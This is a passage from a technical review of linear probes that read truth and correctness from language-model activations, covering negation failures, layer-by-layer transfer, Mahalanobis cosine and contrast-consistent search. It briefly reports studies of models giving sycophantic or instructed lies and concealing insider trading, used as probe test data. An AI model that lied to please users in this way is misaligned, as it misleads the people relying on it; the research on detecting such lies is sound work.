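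The probe did less well on sentences that OPT had generated. Azaria and Mitchell had three people label 245 of these. The layer-28 probe, the best on this test, had an AUROC of 0.76 but an accuracy of 64 per cent, because it classified too many sentences as true. This is the same threshold problem as in the invented example of cities and rivers. When they used 30 per cent of the sentences to set a new threshold, which averaged 0.88 instead of 0.5, accuracy on the rest rose to 71 per cent. Some of the labels were also doubtful. All three people marked "Lima gets an average of 1 hour of sunshine per day" as false, but Azaria and Mitchell point out that it is true in winter.

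### The failure on "not"

Azaria and Mitchell also list the probe's scores for some other sentences. Two of them are negated, "Humans don't need water" and "Jennifer Aniston is not an actress". Both are false, and the probe correctly gave them low scores, but a probe that gave every negated sentence a low score would have done equally well.

Levinstein and Herrmann tested this kind of probe more systematically on negated statements. They found that a probe that has learned to classify "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan" does not reliably classify "Paris is not in France" and "Paris is not in Japan". This is a serious failure, because a model that can use the word "not" has all the information it needs to classify the second pair correctly.

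The way researchers make false sentences may explain this. They take a value from another row of the data, which usually pairs two things that seldom occur together, such as Paris and Japan. In sentences without negation, a signal for close association therefore separates true from false as well as a signal for truth would. The relation reverses in negated sentences, since "Paris is not in France" pairs two closely associated things and is false.

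Marks and Tegmark measured a related reversal in the probabilities that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to their sentences. Truth correlated with log probability at 0.85 for the plain sentences about cities and at 0.95 for sentences such as "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'". The correlations were −0.63 and −0.89 for the negated versions. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model assigned "France" a higher probability than any other country.

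Marks and Tegmark used these reversals to check whether their probes were only detecting plausible text. They trained some probes on 10,000 passages that made no factual claims, each ending with either a model's most likely next word-piece or its hundredth most likely. These probes classified the Spanish sentences well, but did worse than chance on data where true statements tended to be less probable than false ones. Probes trained on true and false statements did much better. In the models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", classified more than 95 per cent of the Spanish sentences correctly. Neither plausibility nor anything specific to a topic easily explains that result, but they concede that it could still reflect what people commonly believe.

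Probes also did better on other data sets when they were trained on statements together with their opposites. Adding negated city sentences to plain ones helped, with most of the improvement coming on negated Spanish sentences. Adding "smaller than" sentences to "larger than" ones helped too, although neither set contains the word "not". The opposites seem to cancel some other property that is positively correlated with truth in one set and negatively in the other.

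### A truth direction and a reversing direction

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth Is Universal*, explained the failure on negation with two directions instead of one. Along the general direction g, true statements lie on one side and false ones on the other, whatever their form. Along the direction r, the sides swap when the sentence contains "not". The model can be written as

h ≈ μ + τg + τsr

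where μ is the average activation for sentences of that topic and form, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and s is 1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one.

A made-up example shows how this produces the failure. Suppose g = (1, 0) and r = (0, 2), with every activation measured relative to the average μ. "Paris is in France" is true and affirmative, so τ = 1 and s = 1, and its activation is g + r = (1, 2). "Paris is not in France" is false and negated, so τ = −1 and s = −1, and its activation is −g + r = (−1, 2).

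With only affirmative sentences, the difference of means is parallel to g + r = (1, 2). The score is then h₁ + 2h₂, with a threshold of zero.

| Sentence | Truth | h − μ | Score from affirmative probe | Score along g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan | false | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan | true | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France | false | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

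The affirmative probe classifies the first two sentences correctly and both negated sentences incorrectly, so its AUROC on the negated sentences is 0. The information about truth is still present, since g alone classifies all four correctly.

How badly the affirmative probe fails depends on the lengths of the two directions. If they are at right angles, the probe's score for a true negated statement is

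(g + r)·(g − r) = |g|² − |r|²

This is negative when r is longer, zero when the lengths are equal, and positive when g is longer. The same probe may therefore give reversed, useless or correct readings of negated sentences. With equal numbers of affirmative and negated sentences, r cancels out of the difference of means, leaving only g, which would explain why Marks and Tegmark's mixed training data helped.

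Bürger and colleagues report that their classifier separated simple true and false statements with 94 per cent accuracy and detected more complex lies with 95 per cent. However, they analysed only one layer, and the balance between the two directions changes from layer to layer.

### How the reading changes through the layers

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a separate linear probe at every layer of four Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Their main results are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. Probes trained on affirmative sentences about cities were almost perfect on new sentences of that kind from layer 4 onwards. On negated versions, the same probes had an AUROC near 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, meaning they almost always ranked false sentences as more likely to be true than true ones. In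 the middle layers, the probes classified both kinds well.

To find out why, they measured how much of the truth-related variance in the activations lay along each of Bürger and colleagues' directions. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 0.38 of the variance and the general direction for about 0.1. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each accounted for about 0.33. By layer 16, the general direction accounted for more than the reversing one, whose share was falling. This fits the calculation above, in which the affirmative probe gives reversed readings until g becomes longer than r.

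Marks and Tegmark had noticed the same sequence in LLaMA-2-13B. Plain and negated city sentences separated in opposite directions in early layers, at right angles later, and finally along a shared direction. The early signal is probably something like association, which the model uses to compute truth after processing "not". Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction picture describes a transition within the model, not a general property of truth directions. They seem right, although the picture does describe that transition well. So an early-layer probe can score almost perfectly on its own data while detecting a property other than truth.

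### Counting and arithmetic

Judging the statements so far requires recalling only one fact and perhaps handling a negation. Poulis and colleagues built nine tasks that require progressively more work. The last column gives the share of total variation in the layer 25 activations that lies along the probe's direction.

| Task | Example | Variance along probe |
|---|---|---|
| One fact | The city of Paris is in France. | 17.0% |
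| Negated fact | The city of Paris is not in Australia. | 13.6% |
| Two facts | A sentence placing Paris in France, joined by "and" to one placing Dortmund in Germany | 29.3% |
| Counting 2 cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille. | 3.3% |
| Counting 5 cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. | 1.1% |
| Counting for two countries | One count for Germany and another for Greece, over a single list of six cities | 1.1% |
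| One operation | 37 + 15 = 52 | 1.0% |
| Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | 0.7% |
| Three operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 | 0.5% |

Truth became readable in early to middle layers for the first four tasks, and in much later layers for the other five. Counting two cities belongs with the easy tasks, probably because the model can check each city separately without counting. The probe for single operations still worked well on new examples, so a signal can be readable even when it accounts for a small share of the variance.

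The signal weakened as the number of steps grew. Probes trained and tested on lists of two cities had an AUROC near 1, compared with about 0.82 for lists of five, and nearly all of the drop came between two cities and three. Probes also failed to carry over from easier tasks to harder ones. The probe for two-city lists scored only 0.57 on five-city lists, and the probe for two operations scored below 0.65 on three operations. All four models showed the same limits on the harder factual tasks.

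It isn't clear whether these are limits on how the models represent truth or on what they can work out. Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the models themselves could answer the harder questions. If a small model can't evaluate (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) by the time it reaches the full stop, it has no judgement about the statement's truth to represent, and Herrmann and Levinstein would not count that against it. The five-city lists are better evidence of a limit on how the models represent truth, because a probe trained for those lists could read truth from them but the two-city probe could not. But the harder statements are also longer, and Poulis and colleagues say they can't rule out an effect of length.

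### Asking the model to judge

In most of these experiments, the model reads a statement without being asked to evaluate it. Poulis and colleagues compared this with a prompt that puts "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it. For simple facts, the truth direction found with this prompt was almost at right angles to the one found without it. Different instructions to judge the statement gave similar directions.

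The instruction made some probes more general. A probe trained on single arithmetic operations had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the three simple factual recall tasks without the instruction, and 1.0 with it. A probe trained on two operations transferred weakly without the instruction, but reached 0.96 with it. The counting tasks remained hard. The pattern was different in the Gemma models, where most of the improvement came from probes trained on counting.

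In control prompts, replacing the final colon with a full stop made little difference. Removing "Answer:" but keeping the question produced directions close to the original ones. Keeping "Answer:" but replacing the question with "Green table running bright" changed the direction somewhat, without the same gain in generality. Both the question and the cue to answer therefore seem to matter. A probe at this position may be detecting the "yes" or "no" that the model is about to write, which would have the same form for arithmetic and geography. If so, the probe would predict the model's verdict better but be weaker evidence that the model tracks truth when it isn't asked to judge it.

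### Do probes know more than the model says?

A probe would be especially valuable if it were right when the model's answer was wrong. Azaria and Mitchell's comparison with OPT suggested that this happens. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) examined disagreements between probes and model answers in detail, using two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. They compared querying, which takes the answer the model gives the higher probability, with probing, which takes the answer that a linear classifier trained on the model's last hidden state rates as more likely to be correct. They used yes-or-no questions from web searches (BoolQ), science exam questions (SciQ) and factual assertions written by crowdworkers (CREAK). They also tried a weighted average of the two methods, and the table shows its accuracy where it improved on the probe.

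| Data set and model | Query | Probe | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, GPT2-XL | 61.8% | 62.9% | – |
| BoolQ, GPT-J | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ, GPT2-XL | 76.1% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| SciQ, GPT-J | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK, GPT2-XL | 51.1% | 63.5% | – |
| CREAK, GPT-J | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

The probe did better than the query every time, and much of its advantage came from calibration, meaning that its probabilities matched how often it was right. The model seldom gave one answer confidently while its activations clearly indicated another. Liu and colleagues call that pattern "deception", without implying intent, and found a significant number of cases only in CREAK. More often, the query was confidently wrong while the probe was unsure, which they call "confabulation". In other cases, the probe and the query were each better on different questions, so averaging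 them could do better than either alone.

The comparison is also uneven, because the probe is trained on thousands of labelled answers and querying uses none. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, querying the fine-tuned model beat the original model's probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, though the probe still led by 1.7 points on BoolQ. Querying the original model on CREAK was about as accurate as guessing, and Liu and colleagues think better prompts would probably have changed the pattern of disagreements.

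The choice of baseline matters as much in newer models. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) averaged the difference between right and wrong answers over 50 questions and used that average to choose among answers to new questions. Accuracy rose from 48 to 80 per cent for Qwen-2.5-7B on four-option science questions, and from 28.7 to 80.4 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions.

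The baseline in these comparisons scores each answer by the average log probability of its words, without giving the model the other options. This penalises correct answers with unusual wording, and a model taking a multiple-choice test is normally given all the options. Armstrong and colleagues note that the baseline also favours confident answers, which are often wrong on TruthfulQA. Their gains over this baseline therefore do not show that a probe would beat the model's own choice when it is given all the options.

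*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) predicts errors from a combination of signals in the model's output, then adds the hidden states and measures the gain in AUROC for a Qwen and a Llama model. One task asks for identifiers that either exist in a fixed knowledge base or don't, and the other is multiple choice.

| Task | Gain for Qwen | Gain for Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling identifiers | 0.0016 | 0.0040 |
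| Multiple choice | 0.0289 | 0.0596 |

All four gains are statistically distinguishable from zero, but only Llama's gain on multiple choice met the study's stricter requirement that the lower end of the confidence interval exceed 0.02. The recall task left little room for improvement, since for Qwen the identifier alone predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.98. A probe can therefore score very well on a task while adding almost nothing to what an observer could learn without it.

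If a probe is only slightly more accurate than a model's own answers, that isn't evidence against an internal representation of truth. If the model uses such a representation to choose its answers, those answers will already reveal most of what the representation contains. The probe should be much more accurate mainly when the model's answers differ from what it represents as true, and ordinary test questions don't encourage such differences.

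It is also possible that the model never represents whether its answer is correct. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) contrasts correctness, which is a relation between an answer and the world, with refusal, which is the model's own decision and so must appear somewhere in its computation. Compared with a baseline that used the prompt, including the difficulty of its question category, hidden states improved predictions of correctness by 2.4 percentage points over all questions and worsened them by 2.5 points among the obscure ones. Both differences were within the noise.

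Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, reports that an average of 60.3 per cent of the probe signal across 14 models overlaps with the model's expressed confidence. The rest could not be recovered from the output, and its size depended on the model's architecture and training. This remainder is the part useful for catching confident errors, because those errors don't show in the model's own probabilities.

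## Whether one truth direction works across subjects and situations

In a transfer test, researchers fit a probe on one set of examples and run it, unchanged, on another set that differs in subject, wording or situation. Azaria and Mitchell's test on a held-out topic is one example. The resulting AUROC is hard to interpret alone, so it helps to compare it with two other scores. A probe trained on the second set shows how much information about truth a probe could have read there, and a classifier that sees only the words shows how well surface cues alone would have done.

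*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) adds the wording classifier to Marks and Tegmark's transfer tests. The classifier was trained on "larger than" sentences and tested on "smaller than" ones. It got every sentence wrong, probably because swapping "larger" for "smaller" reverses the truth of a sentence about the same two numbers. Marks and Tegmark's probe classified 7 per cent of these sentences correctly in the 13-billion-parameter model and 55 per cent in the 70-billion-parameter one. The 55 per cent score is far above the zero expected from a probe that relied on wording, though it is close to what guessing would produce.

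Researchers also compare the directions themselves, usually by the cosine of the angle between two probes' weights:

cos(w_A, w_B) = (w_A·w_B) / (|w_A| |w_B|)

This is 1 if the probes point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposed.

### Seven tasks and seven directions

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) argue against a single truth direction in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They had Qwen 2.5 7B and two other small models answer questions from seven data sets on general knowledge (NQ and SimpleQA), questions that come with a passage (TriviaQA and SQuAD), biology (BioASQ), simple arithmetic (SVAMP) and mathematical word problems (GSM8K). Another language model labeled each answer right or wrong, and they trained a logistic probe to predict this label from the activation at the end of the answer.

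Probes transferred well among TriviaQA, NQ and SimpleQA, which mostly test recall of single facts, but much worse between most other pairs of datasets. The cosine between probes was usually below 0.5, though it exceeded 0.7 for TriviaQA and NQ, and pairs with higher cosines tended to transfer better (a correlation of 0.59). When the researchers forced each probe to use only a few of the activation's 3,584 entries, most pairs of probes shared less than 15 per cent of the entries they used.

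"Orthogonal" is a strong word for these cosines. A cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, and two random directions in 3,584 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 1/√3584, or 0.02. Two probes with a cosine of 0.3 would be far more similar than expected by chance.

The experiments with mixed training data are better evidence. Probes trained on six tasks did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained for it. Azizian and colleagues also used the seventh task's labels to find the best weighted sum of the six separate directions, but this also did worse than the seventh task's own probe. A nonlinear mixture of 16 small networks did no better than a linear probe. But a single linear probe trained on all seven tasks did only slightly worse than the seven specialised ones. Azizian and colleagues conclude that models have several "irreconcilable" geometries of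 truth, which doesn't fit well with that last result.

The failures on unseen tasks make probes less useful in practice. Azizian and colleagues tried to set a threshold that would accept at most 30 per cent of wrong answers on an unseen task. The default threshold accepted 34 per cent of wrong answers on average, and 52 per cent of right answers. The most cautious method accepted 9 per cent of wrong answers, but only 24 per cent of right answers.

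### Better transfer in more capable models

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion in the same month. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. They counted a topic as a success if the AUROC was above 0.5.

| Model | Successful topics, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 |
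| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 6 |

They argue from this that the failure on "not" reported by Levinstein and Herrmann comes from weaker models, not from the probes. The trend is clear, but they probed only one layer of each model. Poulis and colleagues later found that a probe can label negated sentences backwards at one layer and correctly a few layers later, so some of the difference between models could come from the choice of layer.

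Using Llama-3.1-8B, Bao and colleagues then trained probes on all the plain statements, both affirmative and negated. These probes beat chance on sentences joined by "and" or "or", on multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU), and on TriviaQA answers that the model had produced itself. On the exam questions, they generally did better than probes trained on exam questions. As a control, probes on one topic scored 1.0 with the trained model but between 0.50 and 0.58 when its weights were replaced with random ones, so the probes were detecting something the model had learned.

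About 55 per cent of the model's TriviaQA answers were correct. The best probe, used as a filter, accepted 80 per cent of all the answers, and 64 per cent of those it accepted were correct. These figures imply that only about 20 per cent of the rejected answers were correct, but that the probe accepted nearly two-thirds of the wrong ones.

The probes also beat chance when the answer depended on a supplied text, such as when separating accurate news summaries from ones with unsupported content. If this holds up, a direction fitted to plain facts carries some information about faithfulness to a source. However, the accurate and inaccurate summaries came from different collections, so the probes may have detected a difference in style.

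### Why the two studies disagree

The disagreement is partly about what counts as success. If a probe scores 0.65 on a task where a specialised probe scores 0.85, Bao and colleagues would consider that a success, while Azizian and colleagues would consider it a serious loss.

The two studies also used different labels. Bao and colleagues trained on whether statements the model read were true, while Azizian and colleagues trained on whether answers the model wrote were correct. Poulis and colleagues treat these as separate questions, and they probably are, but the TriviaQA result suggests some overlap, because a probe trained on statements also worked on written answers. The tasks matter too. Most of Bao and colleagues' material tests recall of facts. Azizian and colleagues also found transfer on that kind of task, and their worst cases include mathematics. The layers differ as well. Bao and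 colleagues read Llama-3.1-8B at a layer less than halfway up, while Azizian and colleagues' main results come from the last layer, though they report similar results from three-quarters of the way up.

Another drawback of training on a model's own answers is that right and wrong answers can differ in length and phrasing. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, tried to remove these cues by adding the word "True" or "False" after each answer and training the probe to detect whether that word was the right verdict. Right and wrong answers then appear equally often in both classes, so the answer's length cannot predict the label by itself. They trained small nonlinear probes on TriviaQA alone and tested them on two other question sets. The table gives AUROC for ordinary and balanced labels.

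| Model | Labels | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b | Ordinary | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Gemma-2-2b | Balanced | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Ordinary | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Balanced | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Ordinary | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Balanced | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.57 |

Balanced labels improved transfer in five of six cases, even where they lowered the score on TriviaQA. It is less clear whether removing the cues caused the improvement. If long answers tend to be wrong, "False" tends to be the right verdict after a long answer. Only a nonlinear probe can use that combination of length and verdict, and the nonlinear probes did best. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. They also applied the two kinds of probe at different words, so the position may explain some of the gain.

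A probe trained on correctness might also track the model's own opinion of its answer. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) proposes separating the two by comparing the probe's scores on correct answers that the model later rejects with its scores on wrong answers that the model endorses. The correct answers should score higher if the probe tracks external truth, and lower if it tracks the model's judgement. Without such a comparison, good transfer between tasks may only mean that the model judges its answers well on both.

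### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, suggest that both sides are right, because general and specific truth directions exist in the same model. They worked mainly with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, averaging its layer 33 activations over the words of each reply. Their data cover five kinds of truth:

- definitional, as in "A triangle has three sides"
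- empirical, as in the boiling point of water
- logical, as in the rule that if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C
- fictional, as in "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"
- ethical, where the model judges whether an action is wrong

They added two data sets about lying. For sycophantic lying, they asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked again with a biography of an expert who favoured a particular answer. The model switched to the expert's answer 8.5 per cent of the time, and these switches count as lies. Each lie is paired with an honest case, in which the same expert favours the model's original answer and the model repeats it.

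In the expectation-inverted set, the prompt instructs the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user therefore expects falsehoods, so Ying and colleagues label true statements as lies and false statements as honest. This labelling is debatable, since someone who says what they believe is not ordinarily lying, even if the listener expects a falsehood. But it makes the scores informative, because a probe that tracked literal truth perfectly would score 0 on this set and one that tracked the user's expectation would score 1.

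Within each data set, probes scored above 0.95. Probes trained on any of the five kinds of truth worked well on the other four, but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying. The probe trained on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth, which is unsurprising because its labels are reversed.

Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the data sets together, and it did about as well on each as the best individual probe. They take this as proof that there is a general direction the separate probes had failed to find. But that direction cannot represent literal truth, because it has to score true statements higher in ordinary prompts and false statements higher when the user expects falsehoods. It may represent something closer to honesty as the labels define it, or it may combine several signals.

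### A better measure of similarity

Ying and colleagues found that the plain cosine was a poor guide to which probes would transfer. They replaced it with the Mahalanobis cosine similarity, which weights each direction by how much the test data vary along it:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = (w_Aᵀ Σ w_B) / (√(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) √(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B))

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, w_A comes from the probe being tested, and w_B comes from a probe trained on the same kind of data as the test. Across pairs of data sets, a linear fit to this measure accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in transfer AUROC, compared with 56 per cent for the plain cosine.

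To see why, suppose the test activations are (2, 0.1) and (2, −0.1) for true statements, and (−2, 0.1) and (−2, −0.1) for false ones. The variance is 4 along the first axis and 0.01 along the second, and the two coordinates are uncorrelated.

| Probe weights | Plain cosine | Weighted cosine | AUROC of each probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) and (1, −2) | −0.60 | 0.98 | 1 and 1 |
| (0.3, 1) and (−0.3, 1) | 0.83 | −0.95 | 1 and 0 |

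The first pair has a plain cosine of (1 − 4)/5 = −0.6 but a weighted cosine of (4 − 0.04)/(4 + 0.04) = 0.98, because the probes' weights differ mainly on the second axis, along which the data hardly vary. Both probes rank every true statement above every false one. The second pair looks similar by the plain cosine, but its probes rank the statements in opposite ways. Real activations also vary much more along some directions than others. Those in the study had fewer than 100 effective dimensions in a space of 8,192, so most of a probe's weights could change without much effect on its scores.

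The weighted cosine is in fact the ordinary correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. A probe whose scores closely follow those of a good probe will itself be good, so some relationship with AUROC is to be expected. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, explain why it is nearly a straight line. Let s be the gap between the average scores of true and false statements, divided by the typical spread within each class. If the scores are normally distributed, the classes are equally large, and the reference probe separates them very well, then

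AUROC = Φ(s/√2) and cos_Σ ≈ s/√(4 + s²)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Both quantities level off as s grows, and at similar rates, so plotting one against the other gives almost a straight line.

| s | Weighted cosine | AUROC | Straight-line estimate, 0.5 + 0.564 × cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

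The fit held in three models, at several layers, and for concepts unrelated to truth, with R² always above 0.93, while the plain cosine's R² fell as low as 0.06. When the reference was a difference of means, the fit's R² dropped to 0.79. This measure can explain transfer only after the fact, because computing w_B requires labelled examples of the new situation, which could be used to test the probe directly. It still weakens any argument that low plain cosines show separate representations of truth, including Azizian and colleagues'.

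### Separating general from specific directions

Ying and colleagues used repeated erasure to show that directions of both kinds exist. They trained a probe on all domains together, projected its direction out of the activations, and trained another probe on what was left. Repeating this gave five orthogonal directions that worked across domains. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on a test in which a model conceals insider trading.

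They next removed directions shared by smaller groups of domains, and finally trained probes on one domain at a time. Most of the directions these final probes found were accurate in their own domain and close to chance in the others. The first stage was almost certain to find general directions because it trained on every domain. The large amount of domain-specific information that remained afterwards is more informative, although some of it could come from cues that happen to correlate with truth in one data set.

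A second experiment erased everything that a linear probe could use to classify one kind of truth. Probes for the other kinds still worked perfectly on their own data, but they now failed on some of the domains they had previously transferred to. Ying and colleagues infer that many truth directions work across several domains but not all.

The overlap also depends on training. Developers make chat models by taking base models, which only predict text, and training them further to act as assistants. Probes trained on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Qwen models showed the same pattern only when the researchers penalised large probe weights more heavily. Ying and colleagues suggest this change may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic.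 The change could also be a side effect of the same training, and nobody has tested this by reversing the change and measuring sycophancy again.

### How a premise shifts the reading

The text before a statement can also change while the statement stays the same. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) tested this with school science questions, such as whether New York has its shortest days in December or June. Some prompts affirmed or negated relevant premises, such as that New York is in the northern hemisphere, before giving the proposed answer. Other prompts used premises that were unrelated to the question or made of random characters.

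The table shows the average probability that the answers were true, as estimated by logistic probes on Llama-2-7B. The last two columns show the effect of an irrelevant premise on this probability as a multiple of the real premise's effect.

| Probe trained on | Right answer, premises affirmed | Right answer, premises negated | Wrong answer, premises negated | Wrong answer, premises affirmed | Random characters | Unrelated premise |
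|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions without premises | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 1.04 | 0.90 |
| Questions with premises | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.58 |

Both probes' outputs changed sensibly in response to relevant premises, even though one probe was trained without any. But random characters changed that probe's output about as much as a real premise did. Training with premises roughly halved this effect of random characters.

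This finding is compatible with Bao and colleagues' seemingly contrary result that wrong worked examples earlier in the prompt barely affected how well their probes judged the final answer. Irrelevant text may raise every score by a similar amount, as the change from cities to rivers did in the invented example, which would leave AUROC unchanged.

Some sensitivity to context is desirable, since relevant new information should change a judgement. But when a prompt contains a false premise, a model could either accept it or rely on its own assessment of whether it is true. The later layers of the instruction-tuned OLMo-7B responded much more than those of the base version to whether the prompt affirmed or negated the premise. Schouten and colleagues think instruction tuning may lead a model to represent earlier assertions as true even when it would otherwise judge them false. A probe on such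 a model would partly measure agreement with the prompt.

They also changed the premise's activations in Llama-2-13B. Shifting an affirmed premise towards falsity along the probe's direction lowered the probe's score by up to about ten percentage points for answers that the premise supported, and raised it for answers that the premise contradicted. Later computation therefore depends on something along this direction, although the experiment measured the probe's scores for the answers and not the model's output.

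### What failed transfer and joint training leave open

A general direction may exist even when a probe fails to transfer, as in the earlier example about Paris. The affirmative probe failed there because nothing in its training data penalised mixing the general direction with the reversing one.

A probe's success after joint training on several subjects also doesn't establish that the model uses a single truth direction. Suppose that true statements about cities have the activation (1, 0) and false ones (−1, 0), while true sums have (0, 1) and false sums (0, −1). The probe for cities, (1, 0), gives every sum a score of 0, so it does not transfer to sums. The direction (1, 1) classifies both subjects perfectly, but the model might never add the two entries together. Azizian and colleagues' results are consistent with this possibility, because their jointly trained probe did about as well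 as one made by adding the seven separate probes.

Testing on a subject left out of joint training is more revealing, since a sum of unrelated signals from the training subjects should not help with a new one. Azizian and colleagues' probes did poorly on such tests after training on six tasks, but Ying and colleagues cite earlier work in which probes trained on more than 40 data sets transferred robustly to new tasks. Six tasks may be too few to cancel out the cues specific to each task.

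Even a direction that passes this test might play no part in producing the model's answers. When Ying and colleagues steered Llama-8B, most domain-specific directions slightly strengthened its preference for correct answers, while the general direction weakened it. They suggest that a general direction may be a combination of specific ones, and that a probe can read this combination even though only the specific directions affect what the model writes.

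## Searching for honesty and truth features without truth labels

The probes described so far need examples labelled true or false. People make labelling mistakes, and they can't label answers to questions beyond human knowledge, where reading what a model represents as true would be most useful. Some researchers have therefore replaced truth labels with rules of logic, instructions to be honest or dishonest, or SAE features learned from ordinary text. They then have to work out what the direction they found represents.

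### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) starts from the rule that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. Its method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each yes-no question into two texts, such as "Is 91 prime? Yes" and "Is 91 prime? No", and records the model's activation for each. These activations differ partly because the texts end in different words. To remove that difference, CCS subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and does the same for "No".

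The next step is to train a linear probe on the results. Let p₊ be the probability that the probe gives to the "Yes" text, and p₋ the probability it gives to the "No" text. Training minimises the average, over all questions, of

L = [p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalises hesitation, because otherwise a probe could satisfy the first term by always answering 0.5. For the question about 91, some possible outputs have these losses:

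| p₊ ("Yes") | p₋ ("No") | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The probe's score is the average of p₊ and 1 − p₋. If p₊ is 0.2 and p₋ is 0.7, the score is 0.25, so the answer is "No".

The last two rows give opposite answers with the same loss, so training cannot determine which side of the probe means "true". Burns and colleagues scored both readings against the correct answers and kept the better one. Their evaluation therefore uses labels, but only for one binary choice per test set. They note that conjunctions could in principle identify the "true" side, since "A and B" cannot be true more often than A.

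They tested CCS on ten data sets, with tasks such as judging the sentiment of reviews, classifying news stories by topic and answering common-sense questions. The table compares the accuracy of CCS, the model's own answers (adjusted so that the two options are equally frequent) and a probe trained on labels.

| Model | Model's own answers | CCS | Labelled probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
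| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| Average | 67.2% | 71.2% | 83.7% |

T5 accounts for most of the average gain of 4 points, and the gain across the other four models is about 2 points. CCS was also less sensitive to the wording of the prompt, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points against 6.1 for the models' own answers. A probe trained only on Amazon reviews did about as well on average as probes trained on each data set separately, so CCS was not just learning features specific to one data set.

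In the experiment closest to lie detection, Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1 to 83.8. UnifiedQA behaved much the same when the added questions had correct answers, so the unusual prompt may have disrupted its answers without encouraging false ones. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that CCS recovered correct answers that the model represented but was led not to give. CCS stayed accurate when it used activations from UnifiedQA's encoder, which processes the question. When it used activations from the decoder, which writes the answer, its accuracy fell from 81.0 to 73.5 per cent, nearly as much as that of the model's own answers.

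### Other properties that satisfy the same loss

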